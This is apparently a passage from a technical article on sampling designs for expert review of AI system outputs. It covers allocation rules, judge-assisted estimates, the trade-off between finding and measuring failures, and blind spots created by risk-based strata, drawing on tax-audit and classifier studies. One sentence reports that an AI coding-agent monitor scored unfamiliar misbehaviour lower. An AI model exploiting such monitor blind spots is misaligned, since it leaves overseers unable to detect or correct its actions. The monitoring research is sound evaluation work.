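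However, when quotas based only on the judge's scores followed the same proportional pilot and used Pooling, they beat the single proportional sample for 17 systems and the learned quotas for all 19. The pilot's verdicts did not affect these quotas, but allocating a fifth of the budget proportionally seems to have helped by guaranteeing reviews in every bin. For the system whose error had risen by 72% under judge-based quotas, the increase fell to about 25%.

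Averaging the learned quotas with the judge-based ones improved the estimates again, as the following results with Pooling show. A ratio below 1 means a lower error than with judge-based quotas.

| Quotas after the pilot | Systems with lower error than judge-based quotas | Median error ratio | How often the 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-based | – | 1.000 | 93.8–95.1% |
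| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1.096 | 75.2–91.2% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.016 | 92.2–94.0% |
| Half learned, half judge-based | 17 of 19 | 0.926 | 88.1–93.5% |

The mixture of learned and judge-based quotas has the lowest typical error, but it helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons, and its intervals are too narrow for every system. A team that must report a margin of error may therefore prefer quotas that do not depend on the pilot.

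Removing the bias does not fully correct the confidence intervals. With learned quotas and the unbiased Composite estimate, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.0 to 93.0% of the time. The variance estimates were correct on average, but their median was only 55 to 75% of the true variance because a few very high estimates offset many low ones. When Liu and colleagues substituted the true variance, coverage rose to 94.0 to 95.2%.

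### Quotas that change after every verdict

A sequential rule updates the quotas throughout the review, so it does not rely on one small pilot. The simplest version estimates each stratum's variance from the verdicts so far and assigns the next review to the stratum where it would most reduce the variance of the overall estimate. If the first few reviews in a stratum are all passes, its estimated variance is zero, and this greedy rule never assigns that stratum another review.

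TS-Neyman, which Morikawa and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids this by adding randomness. The initials stand for Thompson sampling, a method that makes each decision as if one randomly drawn, plausible value of an unknown quantity were true. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Review at least two outputs in every stratum.
2. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance, (ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²)/X. Here s_h² is the variance of the verdicts so far, s₀² is an initial guess, ν₀ sets how much weight the guess gets, and X is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom.
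3. Multiply the drawn variance by N_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)) and review one output from the stratum with the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The third step uses the same calculation as Wright's procedure for whole-number quotas, with a random draw in place of the known variance. When there are only a few reviews, the draws vary widely, so the procedure still sometimes chooses a stratum that looks safe. As reviews accumulate, the draws settle near the true variance. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares of reviews approach the Neyman shares and that the estimate eventually becomes as precise as it would be with known variances.

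The test of TS-Neyman used an artificial population of 100,000 outputs in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35%. With total budgets of 100 to 2,000 reviews, its mean squared error was at most 14% higher than that of Neyman allocation with known variances. Compared with the same baseline, mean squared error was 36 to 49% higher for equal quotas, 4 to 38 times as large for a simple two-stage pilot, and 5 to 79 times as large for the greedy rule.

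Morikawa and colleagues found similar results on real data. They trained a classifier on online comments and sorted its decisions into five groups by confidence. The error rate fell from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. With 2,000 reviews, the best quota for the least confident group was 703. TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average, while the greedy rule gave it 1,506. TS-Neyman's error stayed within 8% of the optimum at every budget. The greedy rule's error was 1.8 times the optimum with 100 reviews and 34 times with 2,000, because extra reviews do not help a group that the rule has stopped sampling.

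Even the lowest error rate in these tests is about a hundred times the failure rate in stratum C. When failures are this rare, the initial guess largely determines C's quota. Suppose the team sets s₀² to 0.003, about the variance of a verdict in the whole population, and ν₀ to 2. If no failures appear in C, the rule stops at about 420 reviews there, or about 280 with ν₀ = 0.5. A single failure in C would raise its quota to about 1,300.

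This brings back the bias from pooling. With ν₀ = 2, experts find no failures in C in about 92% of weeks, so the estimate for C is zero. In the other weeks they find a failure, but the extra reviews lower the resulting estimate. The estimate for C therefore averages about 0.0075% instead of 0.02%, which lowers the estimate for the whole population by about 0.011 percentage points. This bias is small compared with the standard error for one week, but averaging many weeks doesn't remove it. Morikawa and colleagues' guarantees are for a growing number of reviews, and 2,000 reviews are far too few for them to apply to C.

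Sequential rules also need each verdict before choosing the next output, but experts usually work in parallel and return verdicts in batches. The paper notes that its theory does not cover delayed or batched verdicts. It also recommends minimum quotas for small groups that matter for safety or fairness. A simpler alternative is to update the quotas once a week. Each week's quotas then depend only on verdicts from earlier weeks, so each weekly estimate is unbiased. To keep a longer-term figure unbiased, the team should average the weekly estimates using weights fixed in advance rather than pool all the reviews.

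### Using the judge in the estimate

So far, the judge has affected only which outputs experts read. It can also contribute to the estimate itself, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The team takes the judge's average over all outputs and corrects it by the judge's average error on the outputs that experts reviewed. Fisch and colleagues do this separately in each stratum:

p̂ = Σ W_h × (f̄_h + ē_h),

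where f̄_h is the judge's failure rate over all outputs in stratum h, and ē_h is the average of the expert's verdict minus the judge's verdict on the reviewed outputs. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The only sampling error comes from ē_h, because the team knows f̄_h exactly once the judge has read every output.

The best quotas therefore depend on how much the judge's errors vary, rather than on how much the verdicts vary. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives this version of Neyman allocation for studies in which people check a model's scores on essays or other texts. It shows that good strata group together texts on which the model makes errors of similar size and direction, even if the texts deserve very different scores. If a judge were right about every output in a stratum, the estimate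 would need no reviews from that stratum, even if half of its outputs failed. In practice, the team would still need reviews to know that the judge was right.

Rare failures are a problem here too. Suppose a yes-or-no judge catches 80% of the failures in each stratum of the running example, but also wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable outputs in A, 1% in B and 0.1% in C.

| Stratum | True failure rate | Judge's failure rate | SD of expert verdicts | SD of the judge's errors | SD with the best weight on the judge |
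|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% | 0.400 | 0.344 | 0.302 |
| B | 1% | 1.79% | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.02% | 0.116% | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

Using the judge alone would give an overall failure rate of 0.506% instead of 0.308%. The correction removes this bias but adds noise, because the judge makes 936 errors in C, which has only 180 failures. With the best quotas for the judge's errors (163, 464 and 1,373), the standard error is 0.094 percentage points. The team would do better to ignore the judge, which would lower the standard error to 0.057 percentage points.

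Fisch and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the judge's verdicts in each stratum by a separate weight, λ_h, both in the judge's average and in the correction. The best weight is approximately the covariance of the expert's and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example, it is 0.61 in A, 0.44 in B and 0.14 in C. The quotas become 272, 648 and 1,080, and the standard error falls to 0.050 points.

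The team cannot estimate the weight in C from reviews that contain no failures, but it loses little precision by setting that weight to zero, which gives a standard error of 0.051 points. It should also fix the other weights in advance, using data from earlier weeks, because weights fitted to the same reviews can add noise and some bias.

Fisch and colleagues tested their method on human ratings of summaries, attributed answers and photographs of galaxies, using ten strata based on the judge's predictions. On 2,727 multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 ratings from an ordinary random sample. Quotas based on the judge's confidence contributed to the gain, especially for the galaxies.

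Much of that advantage probably comes from the strata, since an ordinary random sample doesn't use the judge's scores at all. Liu and colleagues found that sampling in ten score bins reduced the error considerably, even without using the judge in the estimate. For at least ten of the 19 AttributedQA systems, the error was more than twice as large without the bins. With the bins in place, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27%. Liu and colleagues calculated the weights for that correction from the complete set of human judgments.

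In practice, a team has to estimate the weights. For preferences, fitting one weight in each of the ten score bins raised the error by 3 to 9%, while the same kind of correction without score bins lowered it by 5 to 38%. Stratifying by score and correcting by score mostly use the same information. The correction relies on differences between the judge's scores within a stratum, and the scores in a narrow bin are nearly equal.

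The gain in the running example is larger, a 25% reduction in variance, because strata A, B and C depend on a different classifier and on the domain, so the judge provides new information. If the team also split every stratum by the judge's yes-or-no verdict, the correction would add nothing, because all outputs in a stratum would have the same verdict.

### Why common outcomes and rare failures call for different starting quotas

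Liu and colleagues recommend that a team without relevant past verdicts start with proportional quotas in five to ten score strata, or fewer if its budget is small. That advice suits outcomes such as preferences, where unequal quotas offer much less benefit than they do for rare failures.

| Outcomes | Reduction in mean squared error with the best possible quotas |
|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena preferences | 1.0–3.3% |
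| HelpSteer3 preferences | 7.5% and 11.1% |
| AttributedQA verdicts | 7.8–69.3% |
| Running example | 75% |

The first three rows compare proportional quotas with the best whole-number quotas, which Liu and colleagues calculated from all the human judgments. For most preference data, even a perfect rule would save almost nothing, so a team has little reason to risk unequal quotas based on a judge's confidence. The possible saving is larger for AttributedQA because some bins contain only one kind of verdict, but in the worst case the judge-based rule produced a large loss instead.

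This balance changes when failures are rare, because even rough guesses achieve most of the gain. A team with no data might guess failure rates of 30% for flagged outputs, 2% for unflagged high-stakes outputs and 0.1% for the rest. All three guesses are too high, the last by a factor of five. They give quotas of 201, 552 and 1,247, and a standard error of 0.060 points.

Unequal quotas help less when the review budget is small. Liu and colleagues found that, for HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the gain from judge-based quotas fell from 7.1% to 2.6% when they sampled a twentieth of the pairs instead of a quarter. With 100 reviews, dividing each of the four task types into ten bins left 30 of the 40 strata with only two reviews each, and using five bins per type gave a lower error.

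The best quotas also depend on what the estimate is for. When Liu and colleagues used the estimates to pick the best of the 19 AttributedQA systems, proportional quotas led to the right choice in 99.1% of trials and judge-based quotas in 97.2%, even though the judge-based quotas had given more precise estimates for most individual systems. A choice between systems depends on the error in the difference between their scores. Part of that error cancels when reviewers read both systems' answers to the same questions, and on average the judge-based quotas reduced this cancellation. A team testing whether a change improved its system should therefore choose quotas that give a precise estimate of the difference between the two versions, which may not be the best quotas for either version alone.

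## Measuring failures and finding failures as competing aims

A team that mainly wants to find failures needs different quotas from one that wants to estimate how common they are. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, treat these as two separate problems. In active search, the value of a set of reviews is the number of targets it uncovers. In active surveying, the value is higher the less uncertainty remains about the total number of targets. For the review team, the two aims are:

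measuring: make Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h as small as possible;

finding: make Σ n_h v_h p_h as large as possible.

Here v_h is again the severity weight. Each extra review in a stratum reduces the variance by less than the one before, so the best plan for measuring failures spreads reviews over all the strata. When the aim is to find failures, the thousandth review in a stratum is as likely to find one as the first. The best plan is therefore to review every output in the stratum with the largest v_h p_h before moving to the next. With equal severity weights, stratum A gets all 2,000 reviews. If failures in B counted more than 20 times as much as those in A, B would get all the reviews instead.

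A simple random sample finds about 6 failures, Neyman allocation finds about 70, and reviewing 2,000 outputs from A finds about 400. But a team that reviews only A can't tell whether B and C contain no failures or 100,000.

A team that cares about both aims can decide how much extra variance, μ, it would accept to find one more failure of weight 1. Minimising the variance minus μ times the weighted number of failures found gives

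n_h = W_h S_h / √(λ − μ v_h p_h),

where λ makes the quotas add up to 2,000. With μ = 0, this is Neyman allocation. As μ rises, A's quota grows, while B and C share the rest in almost the same proportions as before because their failure rates are so low. The table uses equal severity weights and divides the reviews outside A by Neyman's rule.

| Quota in A | Quota in B | Quota in C | Failures found | Standard error (points) |
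|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 697 | 991 | 70 | 0.057 |
| 500 | 620 | 880 | 106 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 413 | 587 | 204 | 0.070 |
| 1,500 | 207 | 293 | 302 | 0.098 |
| 1,800 | 83 | 117 | 361 | 0.154 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 400 | no estimate |

Raising A's quota from 312 to 500 finds about 37 more failures and increases the standard error by only 2%. Raising it from 1,500 to 1,800 finds about 59 more but increases the standard error by 58%, making it larger than that of a simple random sample.

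Asgari and colleagues found a similar conflict when they chose 200 test cases for models that detect duplicated code. With one of their uncertainty scores, the method that found the most failures typically found 92, but its estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 11.1 percentage points. A stratified method found 42 failures with an error of 2.2 points, and simple random sampling found 41 with an error of 2.5. Drawing cases in proportion to the score and reweighting them found slightly more failures than random sampling, 45, with a slightly smaller error of 2.2 points.

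### When finding more failures helps

The case for finding failures depends on someone acting on them. Developers can repair the fault or add a corrected answer to the training data, and support staff can warn a user who received a wrong dose. If the team can investigate only 50 failures a week, finding 400 a week adds little.

The case also assumes that finding 400 failures is worth about twice as much as finding 200, which is false when many of them are near-duplicates. Suppose half of A's 2,000 failures come from a single fault, such as confusing micrograms with milligrams, and the other half come from 100 faults that cause ten failures each. A thousand reviews in A would find about 200 failures and 66 distinct faults. Another thousand would double the number of failures found but add only 24 faults. Duplicates still matter for warning users, since everyone who received a wrong dose needs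 a message. But once experts have identified the fault, a text search may find the remaining cases without further expert review.

Maximising the number of failures found can favour duplicates. Garnett and colleagues consider groups of items in which every member has the same label. The best strategy is to review one item from each group until one is a target (here, a failure), then use all remaining reviews on that group. Counting distinct faults would remove this incentive, but the team can't tell which failures share a fault until it has reviewed them.

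Finally, the failures in the stratum the team searches have to be ones that matter. If the product blocks flagged outputs before users see them, the failures in A harm nobody, and finding a smaller number in B may be more useful.

### When a measured rate helps

A measured rate is useful when a decision depends on it, such as whether to release a new version or keep a repair. Suppose a change halves the failures in A but triples those in B. The total rises from 3,080 to 3,880, yet a team that spends all its reviews in A would find 200 failures instead of 400 and conclude that the system had improved. Retesting the system on failures the team has already found has a similar weakness, because those are the cases developers have repaired.

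More precision is worth little if it wouldn't change the decision. A team whose limit is 0.5% can already accept a system with an estimated failure rate of 0.308% and a standard error of 0.057 percentage points. If a single confirmed failure of some kind would stop deployment, the team needs to look for that kind of failure, however low the overall rate is.

The estimate must also be precise enough to detect the change in question. A repair that removes 500 of A's failures lowers the overall rate by 0.05 points. The difference between two weekly estimates under Neyman allocation has a standard error of about 0.08 points, so two weeks of reviews would probably not reveal the improvement. Within A, the same repair lowers the rate from 20% to 15%. With 1,000 reviews in A each week, the standard error of that difference is 1.7 points, small enough to detect the change. In this case, a higher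 quota in A helps with both measuring failures and finding them.

### An adaptive search for costly failures

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, designed a rule for finding failures and tested it on 70 scenarios from the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers. An agent built on GPT-4o had attempted each scenario between 6 and 17 times, for a total of 824 recorded trials. Each scenario has a fixed impact score: 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for a change that involves payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 for a request that only looks something up.

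The rule uses Thompson sampling, as TS-Neyman does, but it draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario instead of a variance. It then multiplies the rate by the impact score and runs the scenario with the largest result. A model predicts failures from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment, so the rule has some information about scenarios it has not yet run. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed the recorded trials 30 times in different random orders, using the same outcomes for every rule.

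With a budget of 50 trials, the rule found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed choice of trials would have found. Uniform allocation, which runs each scenario equally often, found 24.9%. A simpler rule that usually picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate found 82.1%, so most of the gain was possible without the more elaborate method. With 700 trials, the original rule found 99.7% and uniform allocation found 81.2%. The gap was smaller because few trials were left to choose from.

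The paper's cost figures imply that about 22 of 50 uniformly chosen trials in this test failed, compared with about 44 of the 50 that the adaptive rule chose. Estimating the failure rate from the adaptively chosen trials would give almost 90%, about twice the rate under uniform allocation.

Reweighting could not easily correct this. A budget of 50 trials leaves at least 20 of the 70 scenarios untried, and each scenario's chance of selection depends on all the earlier outcomes. That chance soon becomes tiny for lookup requests, because their product can never exceed 1, while the product for a scenario with an irreversible action exceeds 1 whenever its drawn failure rate is above 20%. The rule therefore cannot estimate the failure rate across all the scenarios or show that the neglected ones are safe. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is merely unexamined.

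The rule also counts every repeated failure of the same scenario at full weight, so a team using it could find many more failures without learning about many more faults. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

### Tax audits that serve both aims

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has separate audits for the two aims. It audits about 15,000 tax returns a year from a stratified random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and it selects other returns by risk to collect unpaid tax. The risk-selected audits play no part in the estimate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

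1. Train a model on past audits to predict how much tax each return under-reports.
2. Audit a fixed number of the returns with the highest predictions.
3. Rescale the predictions, using a setting that controls how strongly selection favours high ones, and group returns with similar values into strata.
4. Pick a stratum at random, with a probability proportional to its average rescaled prediction, and audit a random return from it. Repeat until the budget runs out.
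5. Weight each result by the inverse of the return's chance of selection.

The team can also set a minimum probability for each stratum, which keeps the weights from becoming too large.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated these audits as the whole population so that they knew the true average. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year late. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

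| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions, estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random part, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
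| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version with more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version with less variation | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random sampling, and its estimate had almost no bias. But even in the version with less variation, the estimate's standard deviation was 1.7 times that of the random sample. (The paper calls this a ratio of variances, but the figures are standard deviations.) A random sample of about 216 audits would have been as precise as the method's 600.

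Adaptive Bin Sampling still did better than handling the two aims separately. Its standard deviation was 24.5%, compared with 37.4% when using only the random part of a mostly risk-selected set of audits, and it found only $0.8 million less over the whole period.

An unbiased estimate is not always the closest to the true value in a given year. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 25% for this version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for also auditing some cases at random and estimating from the model. The model-based estimates vary less, perhaps because they reuse audits from earlier years. But averaging over several years does not remove their bias, and the agency would need a random sample to measure it. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public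 uses.

Chugg and Ho (2021), in *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits*, studied the same problem in disease testing and concluded that the two aims are "not in zero-sum conflict". Their weighted estimate of the infection rate is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, though very unequal chances of selection increase its variance. However, in their simulations, a rule that sent 99% of tests to the areas with the highest observed infection rates generally controlled the disease less well than random testing, apparently because it missed new outbreaks.

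### Splitting or sharing the review budget

The simplest compromise is to have two separate budgets. The team could spend 1,000 reviews on a Neyman sample of 156 outputs from A, 348 from B and 496 from C, and another 1,000 on searching A. If the searchers pick outputs at random, the team finds about 235 failures in total. Only the Neyman sample contributes to the estimate, so the standard error is 0.081 points. In return, the searchers can work however they like without biasing the estimate. They can follow a hunch, read outputs similar to a failure they have just found or change their plan partway through.

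If the search draws outputs from A at random, the team can use all the reviews for the estimate. The design is then a single stratified sample with the quota in A raised to 1,156. The team finds the same 235 failures, but the standard error falls to 0.076 points. However, the team has to set the quotas in advance and keep to the random selection, so its experts can't follow leads.

A small group of very risky outputs may justify full review. Suppose the risk score identifies 1,000 outputs in A, half of which are failures. The team reviews all of them, then divides its other 1,000 reviews by Neyman's rule, with 134 for the rest of A, 358 for B and 508 for C. It finds about 526 failures, with a standard error of 0.079 points. But if only 20% of those 1,000 outputs were failures, full review would find no more failures than the raised quota, and its standard error would be slightly higher, at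 0.080 points.

Financial auditors use the same arrangement. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself make the accounts seriously wrong. They sample only from the remaining items, project the errors in the sample onto those items, and add the errors found in the fully examined ones. In the standard's example, a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements, which projects to $60,000.

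### Failures reported by users or picked by hand

The team also learns of failures from outside the sample, when users report bad answers or experts notice them in their own use of the system. The team should add these to its list of failures to investigate, but not to the estimate, because nobody knows how likely the team was to learn of each one.

Suppose users report 200 outputs from stratum C, and experts confirm that 45 of them are failures. If the team gave each failure C's sampling weight of 908, it would add about 41,000 failures to the estimate, 13 times the true total. Adding them with a weight of 1 would also be wrong, because the sample from C already represents every output in C, including the reported ones, so the team would count them twice.

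A report of a serious failure can justify action whatever the estimated failure rate is. Similarly, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider known errors from outside their samples, along with those projected from the samples, when they judge the accounts as a whole.

The team can include the reports in the estimate only by treating them as a separate stratum. Before drawing the sample, it removes the 200 reported outputs from C and has experts review them all, so that each represents only itself. It then divides the other 1,800 reviews by Neyman's rule. The standard error is still 0.057 points, but the team finds about 112 failures instead of 70. The 45 failures from C are especially useful because the sample usually contains none from that category.

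## What a choice of strata leaves unseen

The weekly sample would almost certainly have missed all 45 of the failures that users reported from stratum C. Its estimate of the failure rate is still unbiased, because poorly chosen strata don't bias an estimate that is weighted correctly. But reweighting can't correct the bias they introduce in which failures experts see.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, note that the first point holds even if the classifier behind the strata is unfair, as long as people make the final judgment. They used a classifier trained on comments from one Reddit forum to stratify comments from six others. By their calculation, the strata still cut the number of comments people had to label by 15 to 42% compared with random sampling.

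In a typical week under Neyman allocation, about 62 of the 70 failures that experts read, or 90%, come from stratum A, although A contains only 65% of all failures. Stratum C contains 6% of all failures but supplies only about one in 350 of those the experts read. The people who write review guidelines and choose training examples base their picture of the system on those 70 cases. They know from the sampling weight that each reviewed output from C represents 908 outputs, but not what the others look like.

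### Three conditions for an unbiased estimate

The estimate is unbiased only under these conditions:

- The population list contains every output.
- Every output has a known chance of selection above zero.
- The team uses the sampling weights whenever it reports a rate.

Unlogged outputs break the first condition. Suppose a new voice product generates 50,000 outputs a week that never reach the logs, and 2% of them fail. The true failure rate is then 4,080 in 1,050,000, or 0.389%, but the estimate still averages 0.308%. The team could not detect this gap from the sample, but could find it by comparing the size of its list with a count from a separate system, such as billing records.

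A stratum with no reviews breaks the second condition, because its outputs have no chance of selection. Allocation rules can leave a stratum with no reviews even when nobody has decided to stop reviewing it.

Dashboards often break the third condition by showing the unweighted share of reviewed outputs that failed. If the team raises A's quota from 312 to 500 to find more failures, that share rises from about 3.5% to 5.3%, even though the system has not changed. A chart of failure counts by type has the same flaw, because the counts depend mostly on how many outputs reviewers checked in each stratum.

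### A failing group inside a large stratum

Suppose a new fault appears in stratum C. The system wrote 2,000 outputs in Icelandic, and half of them fail. The week now has 4,080 failures, nearly a quarter of them in Icelandic.

The 991 reviews in C include about two Icelandic outputs, and the experts find about one of the 1,000 failures. In a third of weeks they find none. The estimate is still right on average, but a single wrong answer in Icelandic looks like a stray error, and the experts have no reason to suspect that another 999 exist.

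If Icelandic were its own stratum, 20 reviews would find about ten failures, and the pattern would be obvious. If those 20 reviews came from C's quota, the standard error of the estimate would also fall from 0.111 to 0.062 percentage points. Even Neyman allocation would give the group only about 75 reviews.

It is hard to know in advance that Icelandic needs its own stratum. The fault could equally have affected very long conversations, questions about one medicine, or outputs that contain tables, and a team with 2,000 reviews can't give every such group its own stratum.

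### A stratum that loses its reviews

Suppose last month's reviews found no failures in C. Without a correction for zero counts, the estimated standard deviation in C is zero, so Neyman allocation assigns 618 reviews to A, 1,382 to B and none to C. If the failure rate in C then rises from 0.02% to 0.5%, the reviews will miss all 4,500 failures there.

Experts see none of them. They find about 137 failures in A and B, nearly twice as many as before, and the team reports a failure rate of about 0.29%, when the true rate is 0.74%. The reported standard error is 0.029 points, half that of the original design, so the result looks unusually reliable.

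The team might try to cover C without reviews by applying last month's failure rate at each risk score to this week's scores. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) examine the assumptions behind such methods. They used crowdworkers' labels on comments from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments on three social media platforms during 2022. One approach assumes that a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic as before, which tends to understate changes. Another assumes that the distribution of scores is the same as before within both toxic and harmless comments, which tends to exaggerate changes. A more accurate classifier makes the result less sensitive to either assumption. But if the scores in C match last month's, both methods return last month's failure rate, and the team still misses the 4,500 failures.

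### How past finds shape later ones

A rule that sets quotas from last week's verdicts can create this problem on its own. Reviewers find no failures in C in most weeks, so an unmodified rule would drop C after the first week in about four cases out of five. Without reviews, C would get no new verdicts, so its estimated failure rate and its quota would both stay at zero. A judge that is too confident about C can cut its quota in much the same way.

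Training adds another step to the loop. Suppose developers retrain the risk classifier on the failures that experts found. The Icelandic failures make up a quarter of all failures but less than 2% of these training examples. The new classifier will probably give Icelandic outputs low scores again, so they will stay in C, where reviewers rarely read them.

Testing the classifier on the same collection hides the problem. The classifier flagged about 88% of the failures that experts found, but only 49% of all failures that week. Developers could use the sampling weights in both training and testing, which would correct the shares on average. However, one Icelandic example with a weight of 908 provides much less information than 908 different examples.

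A language model's scores can also drop when a failure is unfamiliar, as they did when OpenAI tested the monitor for its coding agents. That test imitated unknown misbehaviour by removing known categories, so the drop for truly new behaviour could be smaller or larger.

The loop can be broken at the training step. Henderson and colleagues report that the IRS trains one of its main risk models on its random audits and leaves out the audits it selected by risk. This has a drawback, because they also found that including non-random audits helped their own models.

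Henderson and colleagues also show that the loop does not always reduce the number of finds. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax. The predictions were noisy enough that the method still audited many returns of the kind a random sample would select. They caution that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population. Even in this one, the variety did not keep the estimate accurate, but making a tenth of the audits random removed more than half of the bias.

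### Evidence from image classifiers and tax audits

Errors that a model makes with high confidence are often called unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, studied how to find them with a limited number of labels. They trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, then tested it on dogs and cats of all colours. It confidently labelled many white and brown dogs as cats.

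The method groups similar items that received similar confidence scores. It then checks one item from each group and divides the remaining checks among the groups according to where errors have turned up and how uncertain each group's error rate still is. On the pictures, it sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and a group of white cats much less often. It did better than random selection and than checking the least confident predictions first.

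The groups worked because the errors were concentrated. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had observed the same concentration in 2015, when they asked people to hunt for a model's confident errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues found on four datasets that grouping by both features and confidence concentrated the errors more than grouping by either alone. This suggests that a team should not use only a risk score to divide its low-risk outputs.

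The method also needs features that can describe the blind spot. If the images had contained no information about colour, the method could not have used one misclassified white dog to find others and would have done no better than blind search. In most of the tests, researchers had created the blind spot by removing a group from the training data, and a real blind spot may be harder to describe.

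What tax inspectors find depends on what they target. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied US taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people with low earnings. Ordinary audits reveal under-reported tax only on the returns the agency selects, so they cannot show what a different selection rule would have found. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers.

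A simulation compared two selection rules that used the same kind of model and the same audit rate, 1.45% of claimants. One rule predicted how much each taxpayer had over-claimed in credits, and the other predicted total under-reported tax.

| Result of the simulated audits | Rule that predicts over-claimed credits | Rule that predicts all under-reported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average under-reported tax per audited return | $5,952 | $10,164 |
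| Returns with a wrongly claimed dependant | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| Returns with under-reported business income | 31.4% | 83.9% |
| Audit rate for Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate for other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |

An inspector who saw only the results of the credit rule would think that wrongly claimed dependants were a major problem, but one who saw only the other results would think they hardly mattered. The actual audits resembled the results of the credit rule. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, although the agency does not record race.

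Review costs can skew selection in the same way. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. A review team has a similar reason to neglect failures that only an expensive specialist can recognise. The study shows that the target determines which errors and people an audit reaches, but it did not test whether past audits steadily narrowed the selection.

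### Minimum quotas and defensive mixtures

A minimum quota keeps a stratum in the sample regardless of past verdicts. If C receives 200 reviews a week and its failure rate is 0.5%, experts have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in a week and a 98% chance within four weeks. At the old failure rate of 0.02%, the weekly chance would be only 4%, so even one failure is a good reason to raise C's quota.

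If C really had no failures, taking 200 reviews from A and B would raise the standard error by only 5%. But the minimum number of reviews has to depend on the failure rate that the team wants to detect. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure within one week, the team needs about 600 reviews at a failure rate of 0.5% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

Wei and colleagues keep every stratum in the sample by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each stratum's pilot results. In their simulations on 1.7 million online comments, larger pilots helped when violations were rare, because they better estimated the variation in each stratum. Using more strata did not help in that case, because each stratum had too few reviews.

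Defensive mixture sampling, which Liu recommends and credits to Tim Hesterberg (1995), protects individual outputs as well as strata. The team spends a fraction λ of its budget as a simple random sample would and the rest according to its risk-based plan. Each output's chance of selection per draw is then

q_λ = λp + (1 − λ)q,

where p is its chance under ordinary random sampling and q its chance under the risk-based plan. Since q_λ is at least λp, the ratio p/q_λ can't exceed 1/λ. In the example, every output in a simple random sample has a weight of 500, so the largest possible weight is 500/λ. With λ = 0.1, one failure can add at most 5,000 to the estimated total, even if the risk-based plan alone would have given it a weight of 50,000.

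The team can distribute a share λ of its reviews across the strata by proportional allocation and the rest by Neyman allocation. The next table shows the results for the plan that gave C no reviews, with standard errors in percentage points.

| λ | Quotas in A, B and C | Largest weight | Chance of seeing a failure in C if 0.5% fail | Standard error if none fail in C | Standard error if 0.02% fail in C |
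|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 618, 1,382, 0 | no limit | 0% | 0.029 | no valid estimate |
| 0.1 | 558, 1,262, 180 | 5,000 | 59% | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 498, 1,142, 360 | 2,500 | 84% | 0.032 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 319, 781, 900 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.039 | 0.058 |

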